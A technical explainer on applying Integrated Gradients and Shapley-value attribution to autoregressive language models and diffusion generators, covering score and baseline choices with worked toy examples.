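# Integrated Gradients and Shapley values for diffusion and autoregressive generators

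## How the two methods and the two kinds of generator work

Integrated Gradients and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which divide a number computed by a machine-learning model among the model's inputs. A bank's credit model, for instance, turns an applicant's income, debts and years in work into a risk score, and an attribution method gives each of those inputs a positive or negative share of the score. Researchers published both methods in 2017 with models in mind that, like this one, return a single number and always return the same number for the same inputs.

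By contrast, a chatbot builds its answer piece by piece, and an image generator starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. Both usually make random choices as they go. People still ask attribution questions about them, such as which sentence of a source document led to a false claim in the summary, or which word of a prompt led the model to draw a hat on the dog. Developers have adapted Integrated Gradients and Shapley values to answer these questions. How much of each method still applies depends on what its formula requires, which is easiest to see in small examples.

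### Integrated Gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, a method for dividing a number, called the score, among the inputs $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. The score is a function $f$ of these inputs. The method also needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that represents the absence of a signal. For an image classifier, the baseline is often an all-black image.

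An obvious way to measure the influence of input $i$ is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when $x_i$ changes slightly. The trouble is saturation. Take $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ with the input at 2 and the baseline at 0. The score has risen from 0 to 1 and the input is plainly responsible, yet at $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, because the function has gone flat. Integrated Gradients avoids this by collecting gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

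$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the factor in front is the change in feature $i$ between those two points. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so it averages 1/2. The feature changes by 2, which gives an attribution of 1, the correct value.

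That the shares add up correctly is no accident. As $\alpha$ grows, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum over all features of distance times gradient, so integrating that sum must give back the total change:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

This property is called completeness. It holds exactly when $f$ is smooth enough along the line, and it lets users check their arithmetic by comparing the sum of the attributions with the score difference. The gap between the two is called the completeness residual.

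Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a neural network, so in practice a program adds up gradients at $m$ evenly spaced points (a Riemann sum):

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m} (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends somewhere between 20 and 300 points. Every point costs one pass through the network and one gradient computation.

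### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value is older. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which a group of players earns something together and has to share it out. Any subset of the players is a coalition, and a value function $v$ assigns a number to every coalition $S$ drawn from the full set $N$. Player $i$ then receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N| - |S| - 1)!}{|N|!}\, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

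The bracket is the value player $i$ adds by joining coalition $S$. The factorials weight these terms so that their sum is the average increase in value when $i$ joins, taken over every order in which the players could join one at a time.

Shapley justified the formula by showing that it alone satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the value of the full group minus the value of the empty one, $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, which is the same property as completeness. Symmetry requires equal shares for two players who add the same amount to every coalition. The null-player axiom, also called dummy, requires a share of zero for a player who never changes the value of any coalition. Linearity requires each player's share in a sum of games to equal the sum of that player's shares in the individual games.

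Integrated Gradients was also introduced with a claim of axiomatic uniqueness, but later papers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then proved uniqueness from different sets of axioms. One set combines completeness, linearity and dummy with a condition they call symmetric monotonicity.

A game comes with its value function. A model does not. A credit model with ten inputs expects ten numbers, and nobody can simply hand it three and ask what those three are worth. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a way round this under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They define the value of a coalition as the model's expected output given only the features in it:

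$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\, f(z) \mid z_S = x_S \,]$$

This is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their actual values and the others vary as they do in the data. Since that average is hard to compute, Lundberg and Lee offer approximations that treat the features as independent or go further and replace each missing feature with its mean.

Depending on the averaging rule, Shapley values can credit an input that the model ignores without violating the axioms. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a model that computes $y^2$ and ignores a second input $x$. In the data, $x = 5$ occurs only when $y = 5$, so learning that $x = 5$ reveals $y$. The conditional expectation then gives $x$ and $y$ the same attribution, 11.25. The null-player axiom still holds because learning $x$ changes the value function.

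Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a simpler rule, which they call Baseline Shapley. It replaces every absent feature by its value in a baseline input, just as Integrated Gradients would:

$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S})$$

Under this rule, the ignored input gets zero. The rule also gives both methods the same function, input and baseline, so any remaining difference between their results comes from the methods themselves.

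### Where they agree and where they part

For $f = x_1 x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the score rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line between them, where both inputs equal $\alpha$. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is therefore $x_2 = \alpha$, and its integral from 0 to 1 is $1/2$. By symmetry, $x_2$ also gets $1/2$. For the Shapley value, three of the four coalitions are worth 0, because the product is 0 if either input is absent. The input added second therefore gets credit for the full increase of 1. Each input is second in half of the orders, so each gets $1/2$ on average.

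The two methods give different results if the second input is squared, so that $f = x_1 x_2^2$, with the same baseline and input. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $\alpha^2$ on the line, which integrates to $1/3$. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $2 x_1 x_2 = 2\alpha^2$, which integrates to $2/3$. The Shapley values are still $1/2$ each, because they depend only on the function's values at the four corners of the square, where each input is either fully present or fully absent and $x_2^2$ equals $x_2$. Integrated Gradients uses the gradients along a line through the interior, so its result also depends on the function's curvature there.

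In the same example, the Riemann sum above with ten points gives 0.385 and 0.77, which add up to 1.155, a residual of about 15 per cent. With a hundred points the residual is 1.5 per cent. Using the midpoint of each interval instead of its right end reduces the ten-point residual to a quarter of one per cent, so a large residual may be due only to a coarse approximation of the integral.

The two methods can diverge further. For the minimum of two inputs, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(5,1)$, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to the smaller input, because that input sets the minimum all along the line. The Shapley value is again $1/2$ each. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 for this case, but their formula does not give those numbers.) Both answers are correct, because Integrated Gradients measures what happens as all the inputs grow together, while the Shapley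 value measures what happens as they switch on one by one.

Changing the baseline can affect an attribution more than changing the method. For $f = x_1 x_2$ and the input $(1,1)$, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both split the credit equally when the baseline is $(0,0)$. When the baseline is $(1,0)$, both give all the credit to $x_2$. The score still rises from 0 to 1, but $x_1$ has the same value in the baseline as in the input. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ 0 because it doesn't change along the path, and the Shapley computation does the same because making $x_1$ "absent" leaves it at 1. Both methods satisfy their axioms with either baseline, so readers need to know which baseline was used to interpret the attribution.

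### The Aumann–Shapley link

The two methods are related. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with a continuum of infinitely small players, and Integrated Gradients is the analogue of their construction for models. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the connection by splitting each feature into $m$ micro-features, each of which moves the feature $1/m$ of the way from baseline to input, and treating every micro-feature as a player. A random order of entry is then a staircase path from the baseline to the input across a fine grid. As $m$ grows, the random staircases get closer to the diagonal, which is the straight line used by Integrated Gradients.

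For $f = x_1 x_2^2$ the convergence is easy to follow, because the share of $x_1$ works out to exactly

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{6m}$$

When $m = 1$, each feature is a single player and the share is the ordinary Shapley value of $1/2$. The share is $5/12$ with two half-steps per feature and 0.35 with ten steps, and it approaches the Integrated Gradients value of $1/3$ as $m$ grows.

Because of this subdivision, Integrated Gradients assumes that a feature can be partly present. A pixel can be at 30 per cent of its brightness, but a word is either in a prompt or not. A network represents words as vectors of numbers, which a program can scale down, but a word vector at 30 per cent of its length usually doesn't correspond to any word.

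### Autoregressive text generation

Most language models are autoregressive. The model reads the prompt and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The program picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. With $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the generated tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product:

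$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If the four French words had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 (invented figures), the probability of the sentence would be their product, 0.324. In practice people add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which gives a sum with one term per token.

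The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a separate decoding step picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually with two adjustments that *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) describes. Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution, and top-p sampling restricts the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold $p$. With sampling, the same prompt can produce a different answer every time, and one early token can change the rest of the text.

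A language model maps a prompt to a probability distribution over all possible texts, and a single answer is one sample from it. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) describes the model this way and notes that the distribution is too large to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 20 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ candidates. However, the product formula gives the exact probability of any one text, which makes autoregressive models much more convenient for attribution than diffusion models.

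### Image diffusion

A diffusion model learns to undo damage. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, take a training image $x_0$ and blend it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ (independent random values from a bell curve) in proportions that depend on a time $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\; \epsilon$$

The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises, so $x_t$ is a slightly grainy picture when $t$ is small and almost pure noise at the largest value, $T$. The network is trained to predict the noise from $x_t$ and $t$, and its prediction is written $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$. To generate an image, the program draws pure noise $x_T$ and works backwards. Each denoising step uses the network's prediction to produce a slightly cleaner image and, in this original version, mixes in a little fresh noise before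 the next step. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps.

Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found that the fresh noise is optional. Their update rule covers a whole family of samplers, all of which use the same trained network:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\; \hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_{t-1} - \sigma_t^2}\;\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + \sigma_t z$$

The term $\hat{x}_0$ is the network's current estimate of the finished image, computed by subtracting the predicted noise from $x_t$ and rescaling. The last term is fresh noise $z$, whose strength is set by $\sigma_t$. One setting of $\sigma_t$ gives the sampler of Ho and colleagues. Setting $\sigma_t$ to zero gives DDIM, a deterministic sampler that can also skip most of the steps. Song and colleagues report that it produces good images 10 to 50 times faster.

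With DDIM, the starting noise and the prompt determine the image. A stochastic sampler is also repeatable if the program records every random draw. In both cases, "seed" means the fixed random draws that make a run repeatable. Song and colleagues found that DDIM images with the same starting noise share high-level features even when the number of steps differs. A good part of the image therefore comes from the noise, and an attribution whose only players are prompt words does not credit the noise for it.

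An image's probability is harder to compute with a diffusion model than with an autoregressive one, because it involves every path that could have led to the finished image. Ho and colleagues report only a bound, at most 3.75 bits per colour value, for the model that generated their best-looking images after training on the small photographs in CIFAR-10.

A text-to-image model gives the network the prompt $c$ as an extra input at every denoising step. By itself this tends to follow the prompt too loosely, and nearly all such systems strengthen it with classifier-free guidance, a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the prompt is at random intervals swapped for an empty one, the null prompt $\varnothing$, so that a single network learns to denoise both with and without instructions. During generation the program runs the network twice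 per step, once with the real prompt and once with the null prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing) + w\, \big[ \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing) \big]$$

(The formula omits the time $t$ from the network's inputs for brevity.) At $w = 0$ the prompt has no effect, at $w = 1$ the formula gives ordinary conditional generation, and larger values push the image harder towards the prompt. As *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Distillation* (2024) notes, Stable Diffusion uses this formula and denoises a compressed representation of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

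Guidance matters for attribution because it suggests a baseline, the null prompt. At each step, guidance compares the model's predictions with and without the prompt, so the model has been trained on the null prompt. But the model has had no comparable training on prompts with some words deleted, such as three out of seven.

### Masked diffusion for text

Diffusion can also produce text. Masked diffusion starts from a row of mask symbols instead of Gaussian noise. In each round, the network reads the prompt and the partly masked text and predicts a token for every masked position at once. The program keeps some of these predictions and leaves the other positions masked for the next round, until no masks remain. Given "The capital of France is", such a model may fill in the full stop before or after "Paris", because it doesn't have to write from left to right. Nguyen writes the process as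 a chain of partly resolved states, $z_T \to z_{T-1} \to \cdots \to z_0 \to y$.

Like image diffusion, the hybrid refines the whole output over many steps, and its final score has no natural breakdown into a sum of one term per step. It also commits to discrete tokens at each step, as an autoregressive model does. *Simplex Diffusion Models* (2026) applies guidance to diffusion on discrete tokens, using the same random dropping of the condition and the same blend of two predictions.

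### Four assumptions that generators strain

Both methods need a single score to attribute. A classifier supplies one, such as the probability of "cat". An image generator returns hundreds of thousands of pixel values and a language model returns a text, so somebody has to choose a score first. In the translation example, it could be the probability of "noir" given the three French words before it, or the probability of the whole sentence. The choice also determines which words can receive credit. If the score is the probability of "noir", "Le chien est" can receive credit because the model takes those words as input when it predicts "noir", even though they are part of the output the user sees.

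They also assume a meaningful baseline. The product example showed that the baseline can completely determine the split, but both candidate baselines there were ordinary inputs. Generators have no agreed input that represents the absence of input. Naudot and colleagues point out that even an empty string is a valid prompt, and a language model will still generate a reply to it.

Integrated Gradients also needs the score to be differentiable along the path from baseline to input. Suppose the score $f(x)$ is 0 when $x$ is below one half and 1 otherwise, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 1. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so a Riemann sum will normally return 0 even though the score changes by 1. The Shapley value is still 1. Picking a token is a jump of this kind. Image diffusion avoids this problem when the seed is fixed, because each denoising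 step is then a smooth function of the prompt's vectors and the previous image, but the gradient has to be propagated back through the whole chain.

The Shapley value requires a repeatable value for each coalition. With two players, the value of player 1 alone enters the formula twice, with a plus sign in player 1's share and a minus sign in player 2's. The two entries cancel, so the shares add up to the required total. Naudot and colleagues show that this cancellation can fail when the program queries a sampling language model afresh each time it needs a coalition's value. If the same coalition scores 0.6 on one call and 0.4 on the next, the shares miss the required total by 0.1, even though the code has no error.

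## Choosing the quantity to be explained

A generator's score can be a probability, as in the translation example. For text, it could also be the similarity between the original answer and the model's answer when a prompt word is missing. For an image, it could be the value of a single pixel or a classifier's output for the whole picture. Some of these scores are exact, and others are only estimates or bounds. Some also depend on a second model, so the explanation partly reflects how that model behaves.

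| Score | Exact? | Second model? |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, probability or log-probability of the next token | Yes | No |
| Log-probability of a fixed answer, autoregressive model | Yes | No |
| Log-probability of a fixed text, masked diffusion | Only if the unmasking rule is deterministic; otherwise a lower bound | No |
| Log-probability of a fixed image, image diffusion | To numerical precision for a deterministic sampler; a lower bound for a stochastic one | No |
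| Similarity of a new answer to the original | Yes, for a given new answer | Usually |
| One pixel | Yes, for a fixed seed | No |
| An image classifier's score | Yes, for a fixed seed | Yes |
| An average over many outputs | No, sampling gives an estimate | Depends on the quantity averaged |

### Probabilities of a token or an answer

The narrowest choice is the probability of the next token. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) explains only this probability, for example by measuring how much "husband" in a sentence raises the probability that "wife" comes next.

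Even a single token allows several scores. The last layer of a language model produces a raw number, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If $\ell_k$ is the logit of token $k$, its log-probability is

$$\log p_k = \ell_k - \log \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$$

The subtracted term involves every token in the vocabulary, and it can change which prompt word comes out on top. Suppose a toy model knows only "noir" and "blanc". The prompt word "French" adds 3 to both logits, and "black" adds 2 to the logit of "noir" alone. With the logit of "noir" as the score, "French" gets 3 and "black" gets 2. With the log-probability, "French" gets 0, because raising both logits equally leaves the probabilities where they were, and "black" gets 0.57. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree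 on all of these numbers. (In a real vocabulary "French" would keep some credit, for making French words likelier than English ones.)

A contrastive score subtracts the log-probability of "blanc" from that of "noir". The shared term cancels, leaving "French" with an attribution of 0 and "black" with 2. These attributions explain why the model wrote "noir" rather than "blanc". Nguyen cites Yin and Neubig's 2022 finding that contrastive attributions are easier to interpret than attributions for one token alone.

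Attributing a token's probability can rank the prompt words differently from attributing its log-probability, even though both quantities put candidate tokens in the same order. A rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the log-probability, as does a rise from 0.1 to 1, but the first rise is only 0.009 in probability and the second is 0.9. Integrated Gradients on the probability therefore gives most weight to the part of the path where the token is already likely.

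For a whole answer, the program feeds the original tokens back into the model (teacher forcing) and adds up their log-probabilities, which takes an autoregressive model only one pass. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which deals with models that take both images and text, measures how far this sum falls when the program masks the image, the text or both, then divides the total between the two with exact two-player Shapley values. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2024) uses the average per token instead of the sum. For one fixed answer, this divides every attribution by the same number, so the ranking does not change.

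A user who doubts one sentence of a summary can restrict the score to that sentence. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, define the score of a statement running from token $i$ to token $j$ of a response as

$$P(r_i, \dots, r_j \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

where $C$ is the context, such as a set of retrieved documents, and $Q$ is the user's query. A high attribution then means that a source helped to cause the statement, which they call contributive attribution. The alternative, corroborative attribution, looks for sources that support the statement. If the model misreads a passage, the passage contributed to the resulting error without supporting it, and a search for supporting sources may miss it.

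### Likelihoods of diffusion models

A masked diffusion model can reveal the words of a text in many orders, and the probability of the text is a sum over all of them. For 16 tokens revealed one at a time there are about 21 trillion orders. The usual substitute is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, for which *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) gives a simple formula. With a prompt $x$ added, it reads

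$$\log P(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\, z_t}\left[ \frac{1}{t} \sum_{i\ \text{masked}} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z_t) \right]$$

The program draws a masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1, masks each token of $y$ with probability $t$ to get $z_t$, and checks how well the network predicts the masked tokens. It repeats this many times and averages the results. According to *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), an accurate estimate needs at least 256 evaluation points, while an autoregressive model needs only a single pass.

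Lower bounds can distort attributions, because attributions come from differences, and the difference between two lower bounds can be larger or smaller than the true difference. If the true log-probability of an answer is −10 with a prompt word and −12 without it, the word contributes 2. But if the lower bounds are −13 and −12.5, the estimated contribution is −0.5, and the word appears to make the answer less likely.

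Papers differ on how loose the bound is in practice. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) treats the bound's bias as negligible for a well-trained model and focuses on the random error of the estimate. In *DUEL*, Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) object that the bound also describes the wrong sampler, because it assumes that the model reveals positions in a random order, while LLaDA and other leading open models use a deterministic rule, such as revealing the most confident predictions first.

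Under a deterministic rule, only one order can produce a given text, so the sum has a single term. To compute it, the program starts from a fully masked text and uses the rule to choose the next positions. It adds the log-probabilities of the true tokens there, fills those tokens in and repeats. The result is exact and takes at most one pass per token. On six multiple-choice tasks in which LLaDA-8B picks the answer with the highest likelihood, average accuracy rose from 54.3 per cent with the bound to 58.5 per cent with exact likelihoods under a left-to-right rule. The choice of likelihood can therefore change which answer scores highest, though this doesn't directly refute *LLaDA 1.5*, since the two likelihoods belong to different samplers.

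The replay isn't exact for samplers that choose positions at random or mask tokens again after revealing them. Turok and colleagues use the replay to evaluate models. In attribution, the most confident positions may change with the prompt, so the program would have to replay the rule for every coalition, and the score could jump where the order changes.

Image diffusion has a similar split. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (Song, Murray and colleagues, 2021) points out that one trained network defines both a stochastic and a deterministic generator. For the stochastic generator, the paper can only bound the likelihood of an image. The deterministic generator follows an ordinary differential equation from noise to image, and a numerical solver can compute the likelihood by tracking how the equation stretches or compresses the space of images along the way. *Score-Based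 Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) had already used this method to compute exact likelihoods. The two generators have the same distribution only under ideal conditions, so the likelihood computed for the deterministic generator is not exact for the stochastic one.

### Scores taken from new outputs

Many methods avoid likelihoods. They have the model generate a new output from each changed prompt and measure how similar it is to the original output. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) compares word counts, giving more weight to rarer words. This requires no second model, but word counts capture meaning only roughly. If all words are weighted equally, "Le chien est noir" (the dog is black) has a similarity of 0.75 to "Le chat est noir" (the cat is black) and 0.82 to its own negation, "Le chien n'est pas noir" (the dog is not black).

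The usual remedy is an embedding model, a separate network that turns a text into a vector meant to represent its meaning. *BottleHumor* (2025) adapts TokenSHAP by treating whole sentences as players and measuring similarity with the embedding model bge-large-en-v1.5.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the log-probability of the original answer with several such measures, including embedding similarity, BERTScore (which matches the two texts token by token using vectors from a language model) and the probability that a separate summarisation model assigns to the original text after reading the new one. On a news summariser and a question-answering model, embedding similarity and BERTScore ranked the input passages similarly, but the log-probability rankings clearly differed from all the others. The log-probability rankings also performed best in tests that removed the top-ranked passages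 and measured the damage with several scores, so the researchers recommend log-probability wherever it is available.

Their user study gave the opposite result to the automated tests. Of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 54.5 per cent thought the BERTScore attributions explained the summary more faithfully, 35.2 per cent chose log-probability, and the rest saw no difference. Another attribution algorithm gave a similar split. But the participants could only judge how plausible the attributions looked. The researchers acknowledge that the study measured perceived faithfulness, and I see no reason to prefer it to the automated tests on this point.

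For images, the simplest score is the value of a single pixel, which is exact when the seed is fixed but rarely matches what people want to know. If dropping a word from the prompt moves a dog slightly to the left, a pixel can change from brown fur to green grass even though the dog looks the same. To explain why a dog is wearing a hat, a developer would more likely run an image classifier on the picture and use its score for "hat". The attribution then covers both the generator and the classifier, so if the classifier mistakes a pair of ears for a hat, the attribution explains that mistake.

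All these scores concern one output. To explain a tendency, such as how often the prompt leads to a hat, one has to average the score over many seeds. If half the images show a hat, an average over 100 seeds has a standard error of five percentage points, which can hide the effect of a minor word. Other scores describe a whole set of images. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), which treats the contributors of training data as the players, allows scores such as the Fréchet Inception distance. This distance uses a separate image network to compare the statistics of generated and real images.

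### The Attribution Contract

Two attributions can use the same score and still answer different questions. Nguyen proposes that anyone reporting an attribution should state five things, together called an Attribution Contract:

- the score, meaning the model quantity to be divided, such as a logit or a log-probability
- the conditioning, meaning what stays fixed
- the target output, such as one token, an intermediate state or a whole text
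- the generative process that leads to the target
- the eligible features, meaning the inputs that can receive credit

The attribution method keeps any fixed part of the model's input at its actual value. In Integrated Gradients, this is the same as setting that part's baseline to its actual value, so its attribution is exactly zero.

For autoregressive models, Nguyen describes three settings. Local next-token attribution explains "noir" from both the English prompt and the French words "Le chien est", with neither held fixed. In Nguyen's illustration, most of the credit goes to the French words. Prompt-conditioned attribution uses the same score and target but holds "Le chien est" fixed, and the credit moves to "black" in the prompt. These attributions add up to the prompt's contribution given the French prefix, which excludes the prompt's effect on the prefix itself. Span-level attribution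 explains the joint log-probability of all four French words, and only the prompt can receive credit.

The masked diffusion model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" again illustrates the three diffusion settings. State-level attribution explains one partly masked state from the prompt and the states before it. Denoising-stage attribution treats the stages as features. It perturbs one stage and measures the change in the log-probability of the final text, to find when the model selected Paris over other capitals. Prompt-to-output attribution divides the log-probability of the final text among prompt words such as "France" and "capital". The contract doesn't include a way to compute that log-probability, so the user still has to choose between a bound and an exact replay.

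### How much the choices matter

Nguyen tested the autoregressive settings on OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The model answered 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public dataset, with at most 16 tokens per answer. Nguyen then applied Integrated Gradients to the logit of each generated token, using zero vectors as the baseline.

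In the local next-token setting, the tokens the model had already generated received 29 per cent of the attribution mass (the sum of the absolute attributions), and the question received 25 per cent. The system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the question, received 10 per cent. The remaining 36 per cent went to formatting tokens, much of it to the marker that opens the sequence. If formatting tokens are excluded, the generated tokens' share rises to 45 per cent. The proportions could differ for longer answers, which contain more generated tokens.

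Nguyen next changed one element of the contract at a time and compared the rankings of the prompt tokens by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Fixing the generated prefix gave a correlation of 0.63 with the original ranking. Changing only the score had a similar effect:

| Comparison | Spearman correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
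| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Prefix eligible and prefix fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The toy example with "noir" and "blanc" shows why some disagreement is inevitable. Numerical error may account for part of the disagreement here, because the switching between sub-networks makes Integrated Gradients inaccurate on this model. Nguyen doesn't report how much a ranking changes with the number of integration steps, which would help to show how much of the disagreement is numerical error.

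### The self-attribution fallacy

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating credit given to generated tokens as evidence about the prompt. Suppose a source document gives the day of a minister's resignation as Thursday, but a model's summary has "The minister resigned on Tuesday". A local next-token attribution for "Tuesday" assigns most of the credit to "resigned on". A developer would commit the fallacy by concluding from this that the source played little part and that the model made up the day from its own earlier words.

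The attribution is correct, since "resigned on" does make a weekday likely. But the developer wanted to know which part of the source led to the wrong day. To answer that, the method should hold the summary's earlier words fixed and assign credit only to the source. It might then identify another source sentence that mentions Tuesday. The two attributions suggest different repairs, one to how the model continues its own text and the other to how it handles the source.

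With the prefix fixed, prompt-conditioned attribution also misses the source's indirect influence. For example, the source may have led the model to write a misleading phrase that in turn led it to write "Tuesday". A low score for a source passage means only that the passage added little given the earlier words.

### Re-scoring and regeneration

After removing a word from the prompt, a program can either measure the new probability of the original answer (re-scoring) or let the model write a new answer (regeneration). Cohen-Wang and colleagues re-score, while TokenSHAP regenerates. Enouen and colleagues also regenerate, and they treat input tokens as voters choosing among the answers the model produces, so they don't need a list of candidate answers beforehand.

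The results can be far apart, as the translation prompt shows. With the full prompt, the four French words have the same probabilities as before, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. The figures that follow are also invented.

Without "black", the first three words are as likely as before, but the probability of "noir" falls to 0.01. Re-scoring gives a drop of 3.9 in the sentence's log-probability. Without "French", the prompt no longer specifies the target language, and the probability of "Le" falls from 0.9 to 0.2. The other three probabilities don't change, because the program supplies "Le" as context, which is enough to indicate that the answer is in French. The drop is only 1.5, so "black" matters more.

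Regeneration reverses the order, making "French" matter far more than "black". Without "black", the model writes "Le chien est", which has a word-count similarity of 0.87 to the original, a drop of 0.13. Without "French", it writes the Spanish "El perro es negro", which shares no words with the original, so the similarity drops by 1.

Both rankings are right. Re-scoring shows what made this sentence likely, and regeneration shows what the user would have received instead. Regeneration can miss smaller effects. If removing "The" lowers the probability of "noir" from 0.5 to 0.4 but "noir" remains the most likely word, greedy decoding produces the same sentence and "The" gets no credit. Re-scoring registers a drop of 0.22 in natural log-probability.

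The choice between re-scoring and regeneration often depends on access to the model. Re-scoring needs the probabilities of the original tokens, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues warn that these tokens can become very unlikely under a changed prompt. A service that returns only the few most likely tokens may then omit the original ones, whereas regeneration needs only the text. For image generators, re-scoring requires one of the diffusion likelihoods described above, so regenerating with the same seed is usually simpler.

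## Choosing a baseline: what it means for an input to be absent

Re-scoring and regeneration both start by removing part of the prompt. To remove "black" from the translation prompt, a program can delete the word, replace it with another, or keep its position and feed the model a vector that represents a missing word. Shapley values work with all three methods. Integrated Gradients needs a baseline vector for every position because its path passes through intermediate points between the baseline and the actual input.

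| Baseline | Question it asks about a word | Did a typical autoregressive model meet it in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | What changes as the word's vector grows from nothing? | No |
| Padding token | What if a filler symbol stood here? | Hardly, because training usually hides padding from the model |
| Deletion | What if nobody had written the word? | Often, if the remaining text reads naturally |
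| Empty string | What if there were no prompt? | Yes, as the start of a document, but rarely as a user's request |
| Sampled replacement | What if another word stood here? | Often, if the replacement fits its context |
| Mask token | What if an unknown word stood here? | No, but masked models did |

### Zero vectors and padding tokens

The zero vector is the easiest baseline to program, and researchers still use it. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) looks for words that lead a model to classify a text as part of a test rather than real use. It applies Integrated Gradients to two Phi-3 models, with a zero baseline and 50 points on the path. The score is the difference between the logits of "Evaluation" and "Deployment". The researchers set the gradients of their classification instructions to zero so only the text under study receives credit.

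Discarding the instructions' share of the attribution can give the text a different score than holding the instructions fixed. In the product example $f = x_1 x_2$, with $x_1$ as the instructions and $x_2$ as the text, the text gets 1/2 if we discard the instructions' share and 1 if we hold the instructions fixed. With a zero baseline for the whole input, the early gradients also come from a prompt in which the instructions are almost absent.

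*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) gives an example of how gradients near a zero baseline can distort Integrated Gradients. Meta's LLaMA-3.2 predicts whether "liberal" or "conservative" comes next, and the decisive clue in the prompt is "Columbia". Integrated Gradients gave so much weight to the first few tokens that "Columbia" hardly stood out. The researchers plotted the gradient at several points on the path. Near the baseline, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest positions, so this part of the path dominated the integral. The researchers attributed this concentration to attention sinks, which are early tokens that draw much of a model's attention regardless of their meaning. Further along the path, words such as "and" often had the largest gradient.

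*Jacobian Scopes* may exaggerate the problem by the way it totals attributions. A token's attribution is usually the signed sum of the attributions for each dimension of its vector. *Jacobian Scopes* instead takes the length of the attribution vector, so two dimensions with +5 and −5 come to 7.1 rather than 0. This matters because Llama models rescale each token's vector to a standard length before every layer. When a function doesn't depend on a vector's length, its gradient grows as the vector shrinks, but the gradient is at right angles to the vector, so its contributions cancel in the signed sum but still add to the length of the attribution vector.

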